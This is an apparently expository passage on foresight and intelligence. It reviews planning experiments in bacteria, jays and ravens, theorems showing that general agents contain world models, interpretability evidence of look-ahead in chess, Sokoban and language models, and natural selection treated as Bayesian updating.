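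A long delay between an act and its benefit is weaker evidence of foresight than it seems. Clark's nutcrackers, relatives of the crow, store food in October and may recover it up to nine months later. If the storing is instinctive, the birds don't need to know what the food is for, however long it stays in the ground.

Another sign of foresight is acting for a need that one does not have at the moment, as when a person who has just had dinner shops for breakfast. According to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, only humans can do this, and other animals act for the future only through fixed routines or because of what they want now. But an animal can also act on instinct when it isn't hungry, so this test has to be combined with a new situation.

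The most direct test of foresight is to change the consequences of an act and see whether the animal adjusts before experiencing the new ones. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, and gave them another kind when they were not pressing. They then made each rat averse to one of the two kinds, with the lever absent. When the rats could press the lever again, those averse to the pellets they had earned by pressing pressed less than those averse to the other kind. The lever no longer produced pellets, so the rats could not have learned from pressing that it led to food they now disliked. They must already have known what pressing led to. If they had been pressing only out of habit, they would have continued, at least for a while.

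The rats passed when tested with a consequence that normally followed within moments. Foresight usually means anticipating more distant consequences. The difficulty with the cases below is that hardly any combines all four tests.

### Bacteria that prepare for the next condition

When the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* enters a mammal's mouth, it warms up immediately, then runs short of oxygen later as it moves further down. The thesis *Adaptive Environmental Conditioning* (Mitchell, 2009) describes how Tagkopoulos and colleagues found that the bacterium links the two changes. When they warmed *E. coli* from 25 to 37°C with oxygen still plentiful, it turned down its genes for using oxygen. Across the whole genome, the response to warming had a correlation of 0.39 with the response to losing oxygen. The responses to ultraviolet light and osmotic stress had correlations close to zero with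 the response to losing oxygen (−0.06 and 0.11), so a general stress response is unlikely to explain the link.

The researchers then reversed the usual order, raising oxygen 40 minutes after temperature, so ordinary bacteria shut down their oxygen genes just before those genes would have been most useful. Within a hundred generations, growth in the warm, oxygen-rich phase had sped up by more than 50%, and the correlation measured 44 minutes after warming had dropped from 0.39 to 0.06. Bacteria with a weaker link between warming and the shutdown grew faster and left more descendants, so no individual bacterium had to notice the change.

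The link also ran in reverse, since a loss of oxygen switched on genes for coping with heat, even though heat comes first in the gut. Mitchell therefore looked for a response that ran only in the natural order, and found one with two sugars. *E. coli* meets lactose before maltose on its way through the gut. Lactose switched on the maltose genes to a little over a third of their full response, while maltose did not switch on the lactose genes. After three hours with lactose, bacteria grew slightly better on maltose than bacteria that had not had that exposure. Reversing the order of the sugars gave no advantage, and neither did replacing lactose with galactose or sucrose.

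The advantage was only a few per cent, and preparing also reduces growth. If preparing reduces growth by one unit and being ready adds two, preparation gives a net benefit only when maltose follows lactose more than half the time. Mitchell tested this with three lines of *E. coli* that had lived on lactose for 500 generations without exposure to maltose. In all three, lactose had largely stopped switching on the maltose genes, although the bacteria could still use maltose when they got it.

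Creating a new link proved harder than removing an old one. Mitchell gave *E. coli* maltose followed by a heat shock every day for three months, hoping the bacteria would start preparing for heat when they encountered maltose. Instead they became more resistant to heat at all times, so they could cope with the shocks without predicting them. Baliga Lab's *Adaptive Prediction* describes the first reported case of such a link emerging under controlled laboratory conditions.

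Mitchell, Romano and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms*, also found anticipation in yeast, which survives the stresses of winemaking better in their natural order than in reverse. They suggested that anticipation may occur throughout biology, but the evidence for that is thin. *Indirect and suboptimal control of gene expression is widespread in bacteria* looked at 203 pairs of conditions in another bacterium, *Shewanella oneidensis*, and found two possible cases of anticipation. In the stronger one, growth on amino acids switched on genes useful for digesting gelatin, probably because the bacterium cannot tell amino acids from the short protein fragments in gelatin. But the conditions in most of those pairs may never follow each other in nature, so a low count is not surprising.

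The lactose switch could count as a tiny predictive model by Rosen's definition, since its wiring reflects what usually comes next. But it contains only one prediction and one response, so the bacterium cannot use it to work out what would happen if it did anything else. A single *E. coli* in a laboratory with no maltose will keep preparing for maltose all its life. Only the lineage passes the test of changed consequences, by changing its response after those consequences have occurred.

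### Jays that store food for breakfast

California scrub-jays hide surplus food and dig it up later. *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays* points out that they hide food even if recovering it never rewards them, and that they hide stones when they have no suitable food. Hiding things is plainly an instinct, but it is less clear whether the birds choose where to hide food with the next day in mind.

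*Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known experiment, which Raby and colleagues published in 2007. On six mornings, each jay spent two hours in one of two compartments. One compartment always had breakfast and the other never did. The food was powdered, so the birds could not store any. Then, on one evening, they received whole nuts and could store them in both compartments. According to *Time in mind*, a review from January 2026, the eight birds put an average of 16.3 items in the compartment without breakfast and 5.4 in the other. If they had no preference, a difference this large would occur about 2% of the time.

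*Episodic memory in animals?* describes a second experiment in which one compartment provided peanuts for breakfast and the other provided dog kibble. The jays tended to store in each compartment the food it usually lacked.

This is much better evidence than the bacteria provide. The jays had never stored food in those compartments before, so they could not have been repeating an act that had been rewarded there. They were also full when they stored the food, and would benefit from it only the next morning. The psychologist Sara Shettleworth told Milius of *Science News* at the time that these were the first results in any animal to meet the criteria for planning "unambiguously".

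Shettleworth also suggested the main rival explanation, that jays may inherit a tendency to store food where they have seen little of it, which would spread out their supplies and protect them from thieves. American crows behave somewhat like this in the wild, carrying walnuts up to two kilometres from the trees before hiding them. A jay with this tendency would store food in the compartment where it had been given no breakfast, even if it had no concept of tomorrow.

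Other experiments tried to separate what the jays wanted now from what they would want later by letting them eat one food until they were tired of it. The jays still stored that food where it would be missing later. But they went through several rounds of storing and recovering food, so they might have remembered which choices had led to food they wanted and repeated them. Amodio and colleagues observe that this explanation cannot account for the 2007 experiments, in which the birds had only one opportunity to store food, but that the rule about spreading food can. Together, the two explanations account for all the results that researchers had taken as signs of planning.

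Amodio and colleagues tested the spreading rule with nine Eurasian jays, three compartments and two foods. The compartment changed on a three-day cycle and the food on a two-day cycle. A bird might find peanuts in compartment A on day 1, macadamia nuts on day 4 and peanuts again on day 7. The next food in A, on day 10, would be macadamia nuts. A bird that planned for that visit would store peanuts in A, while a bird that spread its supplies would store macadamia nuts, because they had been rarer there so far. The jays did neither and distributed the food evenly. A second experiment, which alternated food with no food, had the same result.

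That weakens both explanations slightly, since a jay could plan for a breakfast that is never provided without being able to follow two overlapping cycles. Scrub-jays may also differ from Eurasian jays. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* (2024) reports that Canada jays failed a version of the breakfast test. It also reports abundant disagreement about such experiments and some failures to replicate. *Time in mind* still treats the 2007 result as a case of looking ahead.

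In the study of temporal preferences, scrub-jays stored as much food in trays that would return after 49 hours as in trays that would return after one hour. They may have liked all the delays equally, or had no idea of the delay. An animal that stores food for a particular morning ought to care when the food comes back, so it would be worth running the breakfast test with compartments that lack food at different times.

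### Ravens with tools and tokens

Storing food will always be doubtful evidence of foresight in birds that evolved to do it. Ravens do not use stones as tools or trade with people in the wild, so Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath chose these two activities for an experiment published in 2017. Lind (2018) gives the details in *What can associative learning do for planning?*. The ravens first had at least eight training trials in which they learned to drop a stone into an apparatus that released food, and 35 trials in which they learned to exchange a bottle cap for food with a person. They also had five minutes to learn that some other objects were useless.

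In the tests, a raven had to pick one object from a tray that held the stone or bottle cap and three useless objects. It could use the object only 15 minutes later, or 17 hours later in another version. The ravens chose correctly far more often than the 25% expected by chance. They also mostly chose the stone or bottle cap, which could get them better food later, when the tray included a small piece of food they could eat at once.

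The design resembles a 2006 experiment in which Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call had orangutans and bonobos select a tube or hook, leave the room, and come back to use it after an hour or a night. In both studies the animals had to act in advance for a reward they could not see, and the researchers concluded that the animals had planned.

Lind built a simple learner to find out how much of this requires planning. It stores two kinds of number. One, v, is the learned value of doing something when it perceives a certain stimulus, such as taking a bottle cap when it sees one. The other, w, is the learned value of the stimulus itself. After the learner meets stimulus S, does B and then meets stimulus S′, both numbers move a fifth of the way towards what S′ turned out to be worth:

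change in v(S, B) = 0.2 × [u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S, B)]

change in w(S) = 0.2 × [u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

The inborn value u is 6 for the good food, 2 for the small piece and 0 for a bottle cap or a person. The learner usually picks the act with the highest v, with some randomness.

At first, only giving the cap to the person leads to anything valuable. But each exchange raises w for the sight of the person, and from the second exchange onwards this makes taking the cap more valuable too. The value of the food spreads backwards along the chain. Ignoring a small deduction for the effort of each act, the value of taking the cap rises from 1 to almost 6 in 35 exchanges. The small piece of food can never be worth more than 2, so the learner comes to prefer the cap by more than 50 to 1. The learner appears to show self-control because it chooses the object with the higher stored value.

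Lind ran 500 simulated animals through each study. The animals chose the right objects well above chance and reproduced several finer patterns. The simulated ravens outperformed the simulated apes, probably because the real ravens had received more training and had learned in advance which objects were useless. Performance dipped when the tray included the small piece of food and there was a delay, and became nearly perfect when there was no delay. A version without w never learned to take the tool or token, because taking it brought no immediate reward.

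The delays made no difference to the learner, because its stored values do not fade. A dog that has learned to put its toys in a basket for a treat does not forget this overnight either, so extending a raven's wait from 15 minutes to 17 hours does little to show how it made its choice.

The simulation underestimated how well the ravens did with the stone, and Lind had to guess the animals' starting values and how much they had learned about the useless objects. The worst mismatch was in a control that Mulcahy and Call had designed to rule out learning by reward. Two new apes received food for bringing the right tool back, without having to use it, and they did so only 2 times out of 16. If carrying the tool were a habit reinforced by food, they arguably should have learned it. Lind's simulated learner did better than the apes. Lind replied that the connection between tool and food was less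 clear in this control, and that a larger penalty for effort would bring the learner closer to the apes. Both points are plausible, but adjusting a penalty afterwards to fit two animals is not strong support.

Critics had already objected that the ravens might just prefer objects that had brought them food. Osvath and Kabadayi answered in 2018 that the birds do plan flexibly, and defined flexible planning as making decisions about futures beyond what one can currently sense, in areas where one has no inborn predisposition. Lind's learner satisfies that definition. It has no predisposition to collect bottle caps, and it takes one because of food it cannot yet perceive. But it cannot imagine different outcomes, so it is a Skinnerian creature in Dennett's terms. The definition therefore fails to separate planning from learned habit. *Great apes can defer exchange* sets a higher standard, an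 act done now with the intention of reaching a future goal, and concedes that heavily trained apes may pick an object merely because it has often led to food.

This doesn't prove that ravens learn the way Lind's program does, but it makes their success so far poor evidence of foresight. Researchers could use the equations to design a better experiment. After the training, the raven would watch the person refuse bottle caps from another bird and accept corks, and would then choose between a cap and a cork on a tray. Lind's learner would still take the cap, since watching changes none of its stored values. A raven that represented the coming exchange could take the cork on its first try. Only the first try would count, because rewards in later trials would teach Lind's learner to take the cork too. A raven might also take the cork by copying the other bird's choice, so someone would have to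 give the other bird the cork rather than let it pick.

### Two squirrels

Imagine two squirrels in the same wood. When the days get shorter, the first buries acorns because its ancestors who did so survived. It does not know that winter exists. The second notices that the trees are losing their leaves, remembers what happened last year, and concludes that it will go hungry unless it stores food. By December, each has buried a thousand acorns in equally good places.

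Any score that depends only on the outcome in that wood must rate the squirrels equally. If they survive equally well, they have the same fitness. They also have the same optimisation power, because their stores are equally rare among all the possible ways to leave the acorns. A score that also counts effort could rate the first squirrel higher, since it didn't have to think.

To tell foresight from instinct and habit, an experiment has to break the connection between short days and hunger, while leaving some evidence from which a squirrel could work out the new situation. Watching squirrels through more ordinary autumns would not help, because the connection would still hold.

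| Change in the wood | Squirrel with the instinct | Squirrel that works it out |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stores a thousand acorns | Stores a thousand acorns |
| Lamps keep the days long until the snow comes | Stores nothing | Stores acorns when the leaves fall |
| Loggers start felling the oaks in June | Stores nothing until autumn, when few acorns are left | Stores whatever food it can find in June |
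| It moves to an enclosure where it has seen others eat well all winter | Stores a thousand acorns | Stores few or none |

The test works only if the squirrels have evidence of the change. If a disease spoiled every buried acorn without any sign, both squirrels would starve, even though the second had as much foresight as before. The change must also be new to the species. If loggers had come every few decades for a million years, the first squirrel might have inherited a response to the sound of axes. Finally, the squirrels must be facing the change for the first time, before either has learned from a hungry winter. Otherwise, a third squirrel with only good habits could pass too.

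A definition based only on results can cover more environments, as Legg and Hutter's does, and the two squirrels then get different scores. The size of the difference depends on how much weight the unusual environments get. If the loggers come in one year out of a hundred and the wood is otherwise unchanged, the squirrel with the instinct gets through 99 years in a hundred and the other gets through all of them. Their average scores over those years are almost equal, although only one of them can deal with anything new. The scores would separate them properly only if surprises got extra weight, and someone would have to choose which surprises to include.

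Even if a squirrel responds correctly to every change, it could in principle have inherited those responses, like an agent whose card lists enough of them. That becomes harder to believe as the changes get stranger, so a single choice in an unfamiliar situation can be better evidence of foresight than a hundred winters of storing enough food.

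## Whether reaching goals requires predicting the future

How well a creature has adapted can only be judged against an environment. Chen objects that definitions based on adaptation therefore focus on how a creature responds to existing conditions and undervalue preparing for future ones. Chen instead defines intelligence by prediction. People who define it as search can reply that anything with ambitious enough goals will have to predict anyway, and several mathematical results since 2025 have supported a version of that reply.

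### Prediction and benefit

Prediction alone is a poor definition of intelligence. In Chen's example, two people both expect rain, but only one of them takes an umbrella. Their predictions are equally good, so a definition based only on prediction would rate them as equally intelligent. It would also count a weather forecasting system as intelligent, although the system never acts on its forecasts. Chen's other example is a student who has allowed 30 minutes for the walk to school and is only halfway after 20. The student can predict that class will have started by the time they arrive, but the prediction alone doesn't give them a reason to run.

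Some theorists try to explain action through prediction alone. According to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, living things act to keep surprise low. The surprise of an event is the negative logarithm of its probability, so an event with a probability of 1/8 has a surprise of 3 bits and a certain event has none. One objection, known as the dark-room problem, is that a creature that only avoided surprise should find a dark, silent room, where almost nothing happens, and stay there until it starved.

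A common reply is that evolution produced animals that expect to be fed and warm, so going hungry in a dark room would surprise them more than going outside. Chen is unsure whether this is right. Even if it is, "expecting" food here amounts to wanting it. An animal in a famine has good reason to predict hunger, and on this account it looks for food only if it "expects" to eat despite the evidence. Expectations of this kind rank outcomes from better to worse, so they are an objective function.

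Chen therefore defines intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". The benefit must come from the prediction, so staying dry because you carry an umbrella every day out of habit does not count. The predictions can be spontaneous or reactive. Spontaneous prediction means simulating possible acts without an external prompt and revising the results as new information arrives, as when someone plans a route across a city. Reactive prediction is fast pattern recognition, as when someone jumps out of the way of a truck. Only spontaneous prediction resembles foresight, so the definition covers much more than foresight.

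The word "benefit" brings back the objective function. Chen calls the capacity to benefit "gainability" and divides it into two abilities: coming up with possible acts, which form a possibility space, and assigning values to states, which form an objective function. Chen compares the second ability to the way chess programs evaluate positions. The creature connects the two by predicting which state each act would lead to. Together, these abilities and prediction amount to search in an internal model. Chen's definition is therefore more a stricter version of the search definition than a rival to it, and under it a thief who tries codes at the door shows little intelligence.

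*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) defines intelligence as having four properties: motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. It includes motivation because a system that only predicts finds patterns among outcomes without ranking any of them above another.

Chen's version also has problems. Whether an animal licking its wound counts as intelligent depends on whether the observer thinks licking helps or causes infection. Chen accepts this because the everyday concept of intelligence is also partly subjective, but the subjectivity makes the definition less exact. Chen also says that someone who thinks of many possible acts can be highly intelligent despite predicting badly, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that requires accurate prediction.

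### Reward over a long horizon

Someone who defines intelligence by optimisation might answer that the definition need not include prediction, because an objective function with a long enough horizon already rewards preparing for the future. Suppose ten days of autumn precede ten days of winter. A squirrel that eats everything it finds gets a reward of 1 on each autumn day and nothing in winter. A squirrel that stores part of its food gets 0.6 every day. After ten days the eater leads by 10 to 6, but by day 17 the storer has 10.2, so any objective function that adds up at least 17 days of reward will rank the storer higher.

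Legg and Hutter's measure answers part of Chen's objection, because it does not score an agent only on how well it suits present conditions. The measure defines an environment as a rule that covers everything that will happen to the agent, so winter belongs to the same environment as autumn.

Anticipation of any kind helps with long-term goals, and for an animal that lives in a single wood, instinct may be the most efficient way to provide it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued more broadly in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from perceiving and acting without any internal representation of the world. If he is right, even very demanding goals would not require an internal model.

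### How an agent's choices can reveal a model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that Brooks's view fails for agents that can achieve a wide enough range of goals. The agents in the theorem receive a goal and choose actions based on what has happened so far. Their environment has a finite number of states, and taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. A goal is either a sequence of subgoals, such as eventually reaching one state and then another immediately afterwards, or a choice between several such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in ten steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. A goal's depth, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

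The agent need not be perfect. It has a failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The theorem says that anyone who can question such an agent about its choices can calculate an estimate P̂ of every probability P, and that the error is limited:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The estimates get better as the goals get deeper or the agent gets more reliable. Halving the limit on the error requires goals about four times as deep.

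The proof gives a method for extracting the probabilities. Suppose a robot works in a building where pressing a worn button brings the lift with a probability of 0.3, and an outsider wants to find this number without watching anyone press the button. The outsider asks the robot to turn left or right and then press the button 100 times. The robot achieves its goal if it turned left and the lift comes at most k times, or if it turned right and the lift comes more than k times.

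The robot can't do much to influence how often the lift comes, so it should choose whichever way is more likely to succeed. If k is 10, the lift will almost certainly come more than 10 times, so a good robot turns right. If k is 60, it turns left. The outsider raises k one step at a time and notes when the robot first turns left. A perfect robot does so at k = 30, because the chance that the lift comes at most 29 times is 46% and the chance of at most 30 times is 55%. Subtracting a half from 30 and dividing by 100 gives an estimate of 0.295. Repeating this for every state, act and next state produces a complete table of the consequences of each act.

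A less reliable robot gives slightly worse estimates. To stay within a failure rate of 20%, it can turn the wrong way only when the two options are almost equally likely. It may first turn left anywhere from k = 29 to k = 31, so the estimate lies between 0.285 and 0.305. Even with a failure rate of 50%, the estimate lies between 0.275 and 0.315. The theorem's general limit on the error is looser. A hundred presses make a goal of depth 201, since each press takes two subgoals and the first turn adds one. At this depth, the theorem guarantees an error below about 0.05 for the robot that fails 20% of the time.

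The depth comes from repeating one trial many times. The robot needs to know what a single press does and how to calculate the odds for a hundred presses, but it doesn't have to foresee a hundred different events. Still, a table of each act's immediate result is enough to simulate longer plans, by using the result of each act as the starting point for the next.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the recipe in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 acts. Each act could lead to at most five states. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 random steps. After 10,000 steps, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.066 for goals with a depth of 10 and 0.031 for goals with a depth of 200 or more. After only 500 steps, the error stayed above 0.15 however deep the goals were.

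Ten thousand steps amount to about 100 tries of each action in each state. Counting the outcomes of 100 tries would give an average error of about 0.03 for a probability of 0.2, so the recipe seems to recover nearly everything the agents had learned when it uses the deeper goals. The theorem assumes a limited failure rate on every goal, but the recipe worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals.

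However, the experiment is not evidence that agents need models, because its agents were designed to have them. According to the paper's appendix, each agent built an explicit model from its experience and used it to plan. The recipe did succeed in recovering these models from the agents' choices alone. To test Brooks's view, the researchers would have had to train an agent without a built-in model and compare the probabilities the recipe recovered from it with the true ones.

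Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, weakens the theory's assumptions about the agent. The failure rate only has to be low on average over the test goals, and the agent may choose partly at random. The proof treats each goal as a bet. Suppose one side of a bet wins 75% of the time, and the agent's success rate is 10% below the best possible, at 67.5%. The agent must then be choosing the wrong side 15% of the time. Over many bets, an agent with a low average failure rate can rarely choose the wrong side except where the odds are nearly even, and this is enough to recover the probabilities approximately.

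### What the theorem leaves out

An agent whose goals never extend beyond the next step doesn't need a model. If one button brings the lift with a probability of 0.3 and another with a probability of 0.2, an agent that wants the lift immediately should press the first. It should do the same if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. Its choices depend only on which button is better, and a habit can store that. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of even a perfect agent with only one-step goals don't narrow the range of values that any single probability could have.

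The theorem also concerns only what information an agent's choices contain, not how the agent makes them. A printed list of the right moves for all the test goals would pass, because an outsider could read the probabilities off the list as well as from a robot. Such a list contains a model in the theorem's sense, but like Ned Block's conversation machine, it never works anything out. Foresight requires the agent to use its model, but Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan.

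An agent can do well at its goals without knowing that a rare event is possible. Suppose pressing the button jams the lift once in a thousand times. There is a 90% chance of no jam in 100 presses, so a perfect robot would bet against a jam, and so would a robot that believed jams were impossible. Only deeper goals would distinguish the two robots. Nayebi points out more generally that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. For example, a squirrel whose goals cover only ordinary winters need not know about loggers.

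The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other, so it can always go back and try again. This excludes death and any other permanent change. Richens and colleagues suggest that the risk of death might have forced animals to succeed at new tasks on the first attempt, and so to develop models of the world. That is plausible, but the theorem doesn't cover such cases, even though avoiding irreversible mistakes is one of the main uses of foresight.

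*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise their choices and cannot see the true state, as long as their failure rate is below 50%. At 50%, an agent could toss a coin for every first move, and we could learn nothing from its choices. The result holds even in a world where all states look the same. An agent there still has to know the probabilities to choose its first move, although afterwards it can do no better than wander at random until it has made enough attempts, and it may achieve a goal without noticing. The result depends on stating the goals in terms of the true states. If the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, it can be perfect without knowing the underlying world. Cifuentes also notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false.

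### When the rules change

Richens's theorem covers new goals, but it assumes that P, the rules of the world, never changes. This is its most serious limit as a theory of adaptability. An agent could meet all the theorem's conditions and still be helpless if someone rewired the lift.

An earlier theorem, which Richens and Tom Everitt published in 2024, does deal with changed environments. They proved that an agent that can adapt to a wide enough range of changes must have learned a causal model, which represents what causes what. Adapting in this way takes more knowledge than achieving new goals does. A table of probabilities may show that low barometer readings and low air pressure occur together and that storms follow, without showing which of the two causes the storms. The difference matters only if something interferes with the barometer. But the theorem assumes that the agent is told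 which change has taken place, which removes much of the difficulty of an unfamiliar situation.

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, remove that help. In their set-up, the world follows one of several sets of rules, and the agent has to infer from its own experience which one applies. Suppose an agent arrives at a panel that always looks the same, but button A pays under one set of rules and button B under the other. An agent that does well under both must arrive with something different in its memory in each case. Yamin and colleagues measure how different the memories must be on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap):

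difference ≥ 1 − η₁ − η₂

For each set of rules, η is the reward the agent loses by being imperfect, divided by the least it would lose by choosing wrongly at the panel. The full formula also allows for the agent never reaching the panel and for later rewards counting less. If, under both sets of rules, the agent loses at most 0.05 and a wrong choice would lose it at least 1, the difference is at least 0.9. Someone who could see only the agent's memory could then correctly identify the rules at least 95% of the time, if both sets were equally likely beforehand.

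A single bit that stands for "A" or "B" would be enough to make the memory differ here, and that is much less than a model. Yamin and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, that if the memory also contains enough information to estimate how well each act would do on a rich set of one-step test goals, one can decode from it approximately what each act does under the present rules.

Even here, the rules stay fixed throughout an episode. One could get around this by describing a world with changing rules as a larger world with fixed ones, in which "the lift has been rewired" is another state. This works if the change can be reversed and the agent has had goals that involve it. It doesn't help with a change happening for the first time, because none of the agent's earlier goals would have required knowing about that state.

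### The regulator theorem

The idea that control requires a model is much older than these results. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, argued that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that they share the same structure. A regulator is successful if it keeps the entropy of the outcomes low, so that they vary little. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) summarises the theorem, the simplest regulators that achieve the lowest entropy use a fixed rule that assigns an act to each state of the system.

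Such a rule can be trivial. Suppose the task is to keep a room dark whatever the weather. If someone nails the shutters closed, the room is always dark, so the entropy is zero and no regulator could do better. The rule assigns "closed" to all weather. By Conant and Ashby's standard, the shutters are a model of the weather, although nobody could learn anything about the weather from them. The dark-room problem is similar because shutting out the world achieves the goal there too.

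Richens and colleagues criticise the theorem for this reason. Their own result avoids the problem because it recovers definite probabilities that anyone can compare with the real ones. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) add that Conant and Ashby's argument doesn't establish the claim in its title, because it applies only to the simplest good regulators, not all of them.

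Virgo and colleagues offer a repaired version of the theorem. They call something a good regulator if it can start from at least one state and stay within a chosen set of good conditions for ever. They prove that an observer can always interpret the internal states of such a regulator as beliefs about its surroundings, which it updates consistently as signals come in. An observer can interpret the nailed shutters, for example, as holding a single belief, that the weather could be anything, and never revising it. Every good regulator has a model in this sense, but the model may be empty, and it depends partly on how the observer chooses to interpret the system. The theorem therefore holds for thermostats and bodies alike, but it explains very little about foresight.

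### Plans inside trained networks

Theorems about an agent's choices cannot show whether it plans or just looks up answers in a long list. But researchers can look inside an artificial neural network and change what they find. If the network represents a future event and uses that representation to decide what to do now, altering the representation should alter the decision.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero with the program's usual search switched off. They picked puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not, and slightly altered each so that the original best move no longer worked. They then copied the network's internal activity for one square at a time from the altered puzzle into the original. In the middle layers, changing the activity for the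 square where the player would land on their *next* turn had an unusually large effect, and often made the network miss the right immediate move. Blocking the flow of information from that square to the square of the immediate move also made the network worse at finding the right move.

The team also trained a probe, a simple program that reads information out of a network's activity. In positions with one clearly best line of play, it identified the player's following move 92% of the time. The probe shows only that the network contained this information, but the interventions show that the network relied on it. Neither result shows that the network compares several lines of play, as a search would. The team had also chosen puzzles in which looking ahead was likely to matter.

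A network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban provides a better test of Brooks's view, because its designers gave it no model of the game and trained it only by reward. The player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. Thomas Bush and colleagues, in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), trained probes to read from the network's activity which way the player would later move and which way it would push each box. When they added the activity pattern for a different route, the player tended to follow that route. The plans also became more accurate when the network had extra computing steps before its first move, which a stored list of answers would not explain. The game falls outside Richens's theorem because some mistakes in it are irreversible, yet the network still developed something like a plan.

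*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a paper by Anthropic's researchers, reports that the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes in advance. The model writes one word at a time, so it could in principle write most of a line of verse before looking for a rhyme. The researchers gave it a first line that ended in "grab it". Before it began the second line, its internal activity represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings, and the line it wrote ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a representation of "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green", even though this didn't rhyme.

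The intervention changed the words in the middle of the line as well as the last one, so the model was using the ending to choose the words before it. The model also had more than one ending available before it started the line, which is closer to foresight than anything the lactose switch in *E. coli* does. But the model was predicting its own next line, so unlike a squirrel that expects a hard winter, it could make its prediction come true by continuing to write.

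## Natural selection as an optimiser

Nobody gives natural selection a goal, so anyone who calls it a search has to name its objective function. The usual answer is fitness, but biologists disagree about whether selection increases fitness, partly because the word has several meanings.

### A slow optimiser

Evolution meets Yudkowsky's tests for an optimiser fairly well. It keeps producing things that chance would almost never produce, such as butterflies, and we can predict its results better by assuming it has a goal. For example, someone who knows nothing about an animal's genes can still guess that its teeth will suit its food.

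But Yudkowsky also thinks that evolution is a very poor optimiser, and his *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007) calculates how poor. Suppose a new mutation gives its carriers 3% more offspring than average. Its chance of spreading is about twice its advantage, or 6%, because the first few carriers may die young or leave no offspring through bad luck. If it does spread, the number of generations it needs to reach the whole population is about

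2 ln(N) ÷ s

where N is the size of the population and s is the advantage. With 100,000 animals, that comes to 768 generations.

Traits that need several genes take longer. Suppose gene B gives a 5% advantage, but only to animals that also carry gene A. While one animal in a hundred has A, B's average advantage is 0.05% and its chance of spreading is 0.1%. Once every animal has A, B's chance is 10%. So A usually has to spread first, and it has to be useful without B. Selection cannot favour A for its future usefulness to B, whereas a programmer can write code that only a later part of the program will need.

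Calling evolution a single optimiser is also misleading. As *An Alien God* points out, genes for catching rabbits spread among foxes while genes for escaping foxes spread among rabbits. After a million years, both animals may run faster and the foxes may catch no more rabbits than before. Measuring optimisation power requires a ranking of outcomes, and no single ranking fits both species, so at most each population is a separate optimiser.

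### Selection as Bayesian updating

There is also a mathematical case for treating selection as something like reasoning. Suppose 20% of the moths in a wood are dark and 80% are pale. Each dark moth leaves three offspring of its own colour, and each pale moth leaves one. The mean fitness is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. The replicator equation, a standard model of selection, gives each type's share in the next generation:

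new share = old share × fitness ÷ mean fitness

For the dark moths this is 0.2 × 3 ÷ 1.4, or 43%. Two generations later their share is 87%.

Now suppose a doctor thinks there is a 20% chance that a patient has a certain illness. A test comes back positive for 90% of people who have the illness and 30% of those who don't. If the patient tests positive, Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given evidence, gives a new probability of 0.2 × 0.9 ÷ 0.42, which is also 43%. The two calculations are the same. A type's share corresponds to the probability of a hypothesis, and its fitness to how strongly that hypothesis predicted the evidence. Harper, in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009), and Shalizi, in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009), noticed this independently.

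If each type's fitness stays constant, selection also increases mean fitness. The increase per generation is the variance of fitness divided by its mean. For the moths that is 0.64 ÷ 1.4, so mean fitness rises from 1.4 to about 1.86. Variance is never negative, so selection under these conditions never lowers mean fitness. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (Iacovacci, 2026) adds a second term for the effects of mutation, which can be negative because many mutations are harmful.

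The identity with Bayes' theorem is weaker evidence that natural selection learns than it seems, because the replicator equation describes anything that grows in proportion to its size. If someone has savings in two accounts with different interest rates, the higher-rate account's share of the money grows by the same formula, but we would not say that the accounts are learning about interest rates. Iacovacci repeats Shalizi's warning that Bayesian updating follows the replicator equation, not the other way round.

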